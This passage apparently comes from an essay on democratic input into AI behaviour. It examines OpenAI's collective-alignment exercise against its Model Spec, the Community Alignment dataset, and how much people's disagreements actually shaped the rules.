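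An earlier version of this work was one of ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the programme and interviewed some of the teams. They found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and they encourage other kinds of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. An outside organiser could at least ask whether people want a particular AI system at all, which a company that sells one has less reason to ask.

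### Answers that are too alike

People can also seem to agree because the options they are given don't let them express their disagreement. Suppose a developer asks a thousand people to choose between two answers about car-free streets, and both answers cautiously favour the idea. Motorists who hate the idea and cyclists who like it will both pick whichever answer is better written, so they may all make the same choice.

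In a 2025 study that introduced the Community Alignment dataset, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed about 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 leading language models. The people varied much more than the models did. When a developer asks people to choose between several answers from such models, the answers are often too similar for the choices to reveal how people differ. The researchers found that simply instructing a model to produce a set of deliberately different answers reduced this problem.

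They used this method to collect almost 200,000 comparisons and published them for others to use. The dataset records choices without combining them, so no one's choices have been overridden yet. A developer who trains one set of scores on all the data would still run into the averaging problems that Siththaranjan and colleagues described.

The results are a reason to be careful with any figure for agreement on AI behaviour, including the low polarisation in Huang and colleagues' experiment. People on Polis could at least add their own statements, which a rater who sees two versions of the same opinion cannot do.

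### Comparing the public with OpenAI's rules

OpenAI took some care to avoid this problem in an exercise it described in *Collective alignment* (August 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries looked at requests on which people might reasonably want different responses, and ranked four answers to each. OpenAI had written prompts to make three of the answers reflect different realistic opinions, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English.

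OpenAI wanted to know whether people's rankings of answers matched its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants, who didn't read the document, agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

That sounds like broad support, but it tells us less than one might think about whether people agreed with *each other*. Suppose that agreement here means putting the same one of two answers higher. An average of 80% is then compatible with three very different publics:

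| | Average agreement with the ranker | How often two participants agree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sides with the ranker on 80% of pairs and against it on the rest | 80% | 100% |
| Everyone sides with it on 60% of pairs and splits evenly on the rest | 80% | 80% |
| Four in five side with it on every pair | 80% | 68% |

In the first case, people agree with each other, and by their standards the Model Spec is wrong on a fifth of the pairs. In the second, no rule could satisfy more than half of the people on two-fifths of the pairs. OpenAI's breakdown by subject helps a little. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the gaps were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

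Another difficulty is that the ranker may have agreed with participants partly because OpenAI had earlier trained it on data about human preferences, and not only because the Model Spec required it. OpenAI says this training probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the rules.

### Which disagreements changed the Model Spec

OpenAI tried two ways of turning people's disagreements with the Model Spec into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and tested whether the ranker's judgments would match people's more often under that wording. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

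One adopted change concerned political writing. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives the wording before and after. The old rule allowed general persuasive political content, so long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. The new rule allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and explicitly covers any topic, politician or party. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes this wording. The change makes the rule clearer, but a user could probably have got a speech supporting a candidate under either version.

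OpenAI was less willing to change a rule it cared about. Many participants wanted models to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeted persuasion on a huge scale. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said it intended to do so, but postponed the change for more research and product work. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), another summary, the company, not the people it surveyed, still made the final decision.

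OpenAI has a good argument for limiting tailored political persuasion. Participants considered each request on its own, and someone who sees no harm in one persuasive letter to a neighbour may not have considered what happens when a campaign sends ten million of them. The Model Spec gives the example of a father of two who asks the model to talk him out of voting for a candidate. The model should offer relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but it shouldn't tailor its persuasion to him, because then anyone could get tailored persuasion by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. If the father is sincere, the rule overrides his preference for the sake of other people.

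It may also impose a value on those who wanted tailored content, depending on what they would say about the ten million letters. If they would accept the rule after considering the letters, OpenAI has only corrected an oversight. OpenAI could have asked them, but it didn't go back to participants with its final proposals, even the ones it adopted. It lists this as a weakness of the exercise, along with the small sample and the possibility that people won't see such an automated process as legitimate.

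The participants who disagreed with one another had even less effect. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left the rest for later research, so a question that split people evenly was unlikely to produce a proposal. In that case the existing rule stayed in force, and one side got what it wanted because OpenAI had written the rule that way before asking anyone. OpenAI concedes that no single default will satisfy everyone on some matters, and suggests future models might have several.
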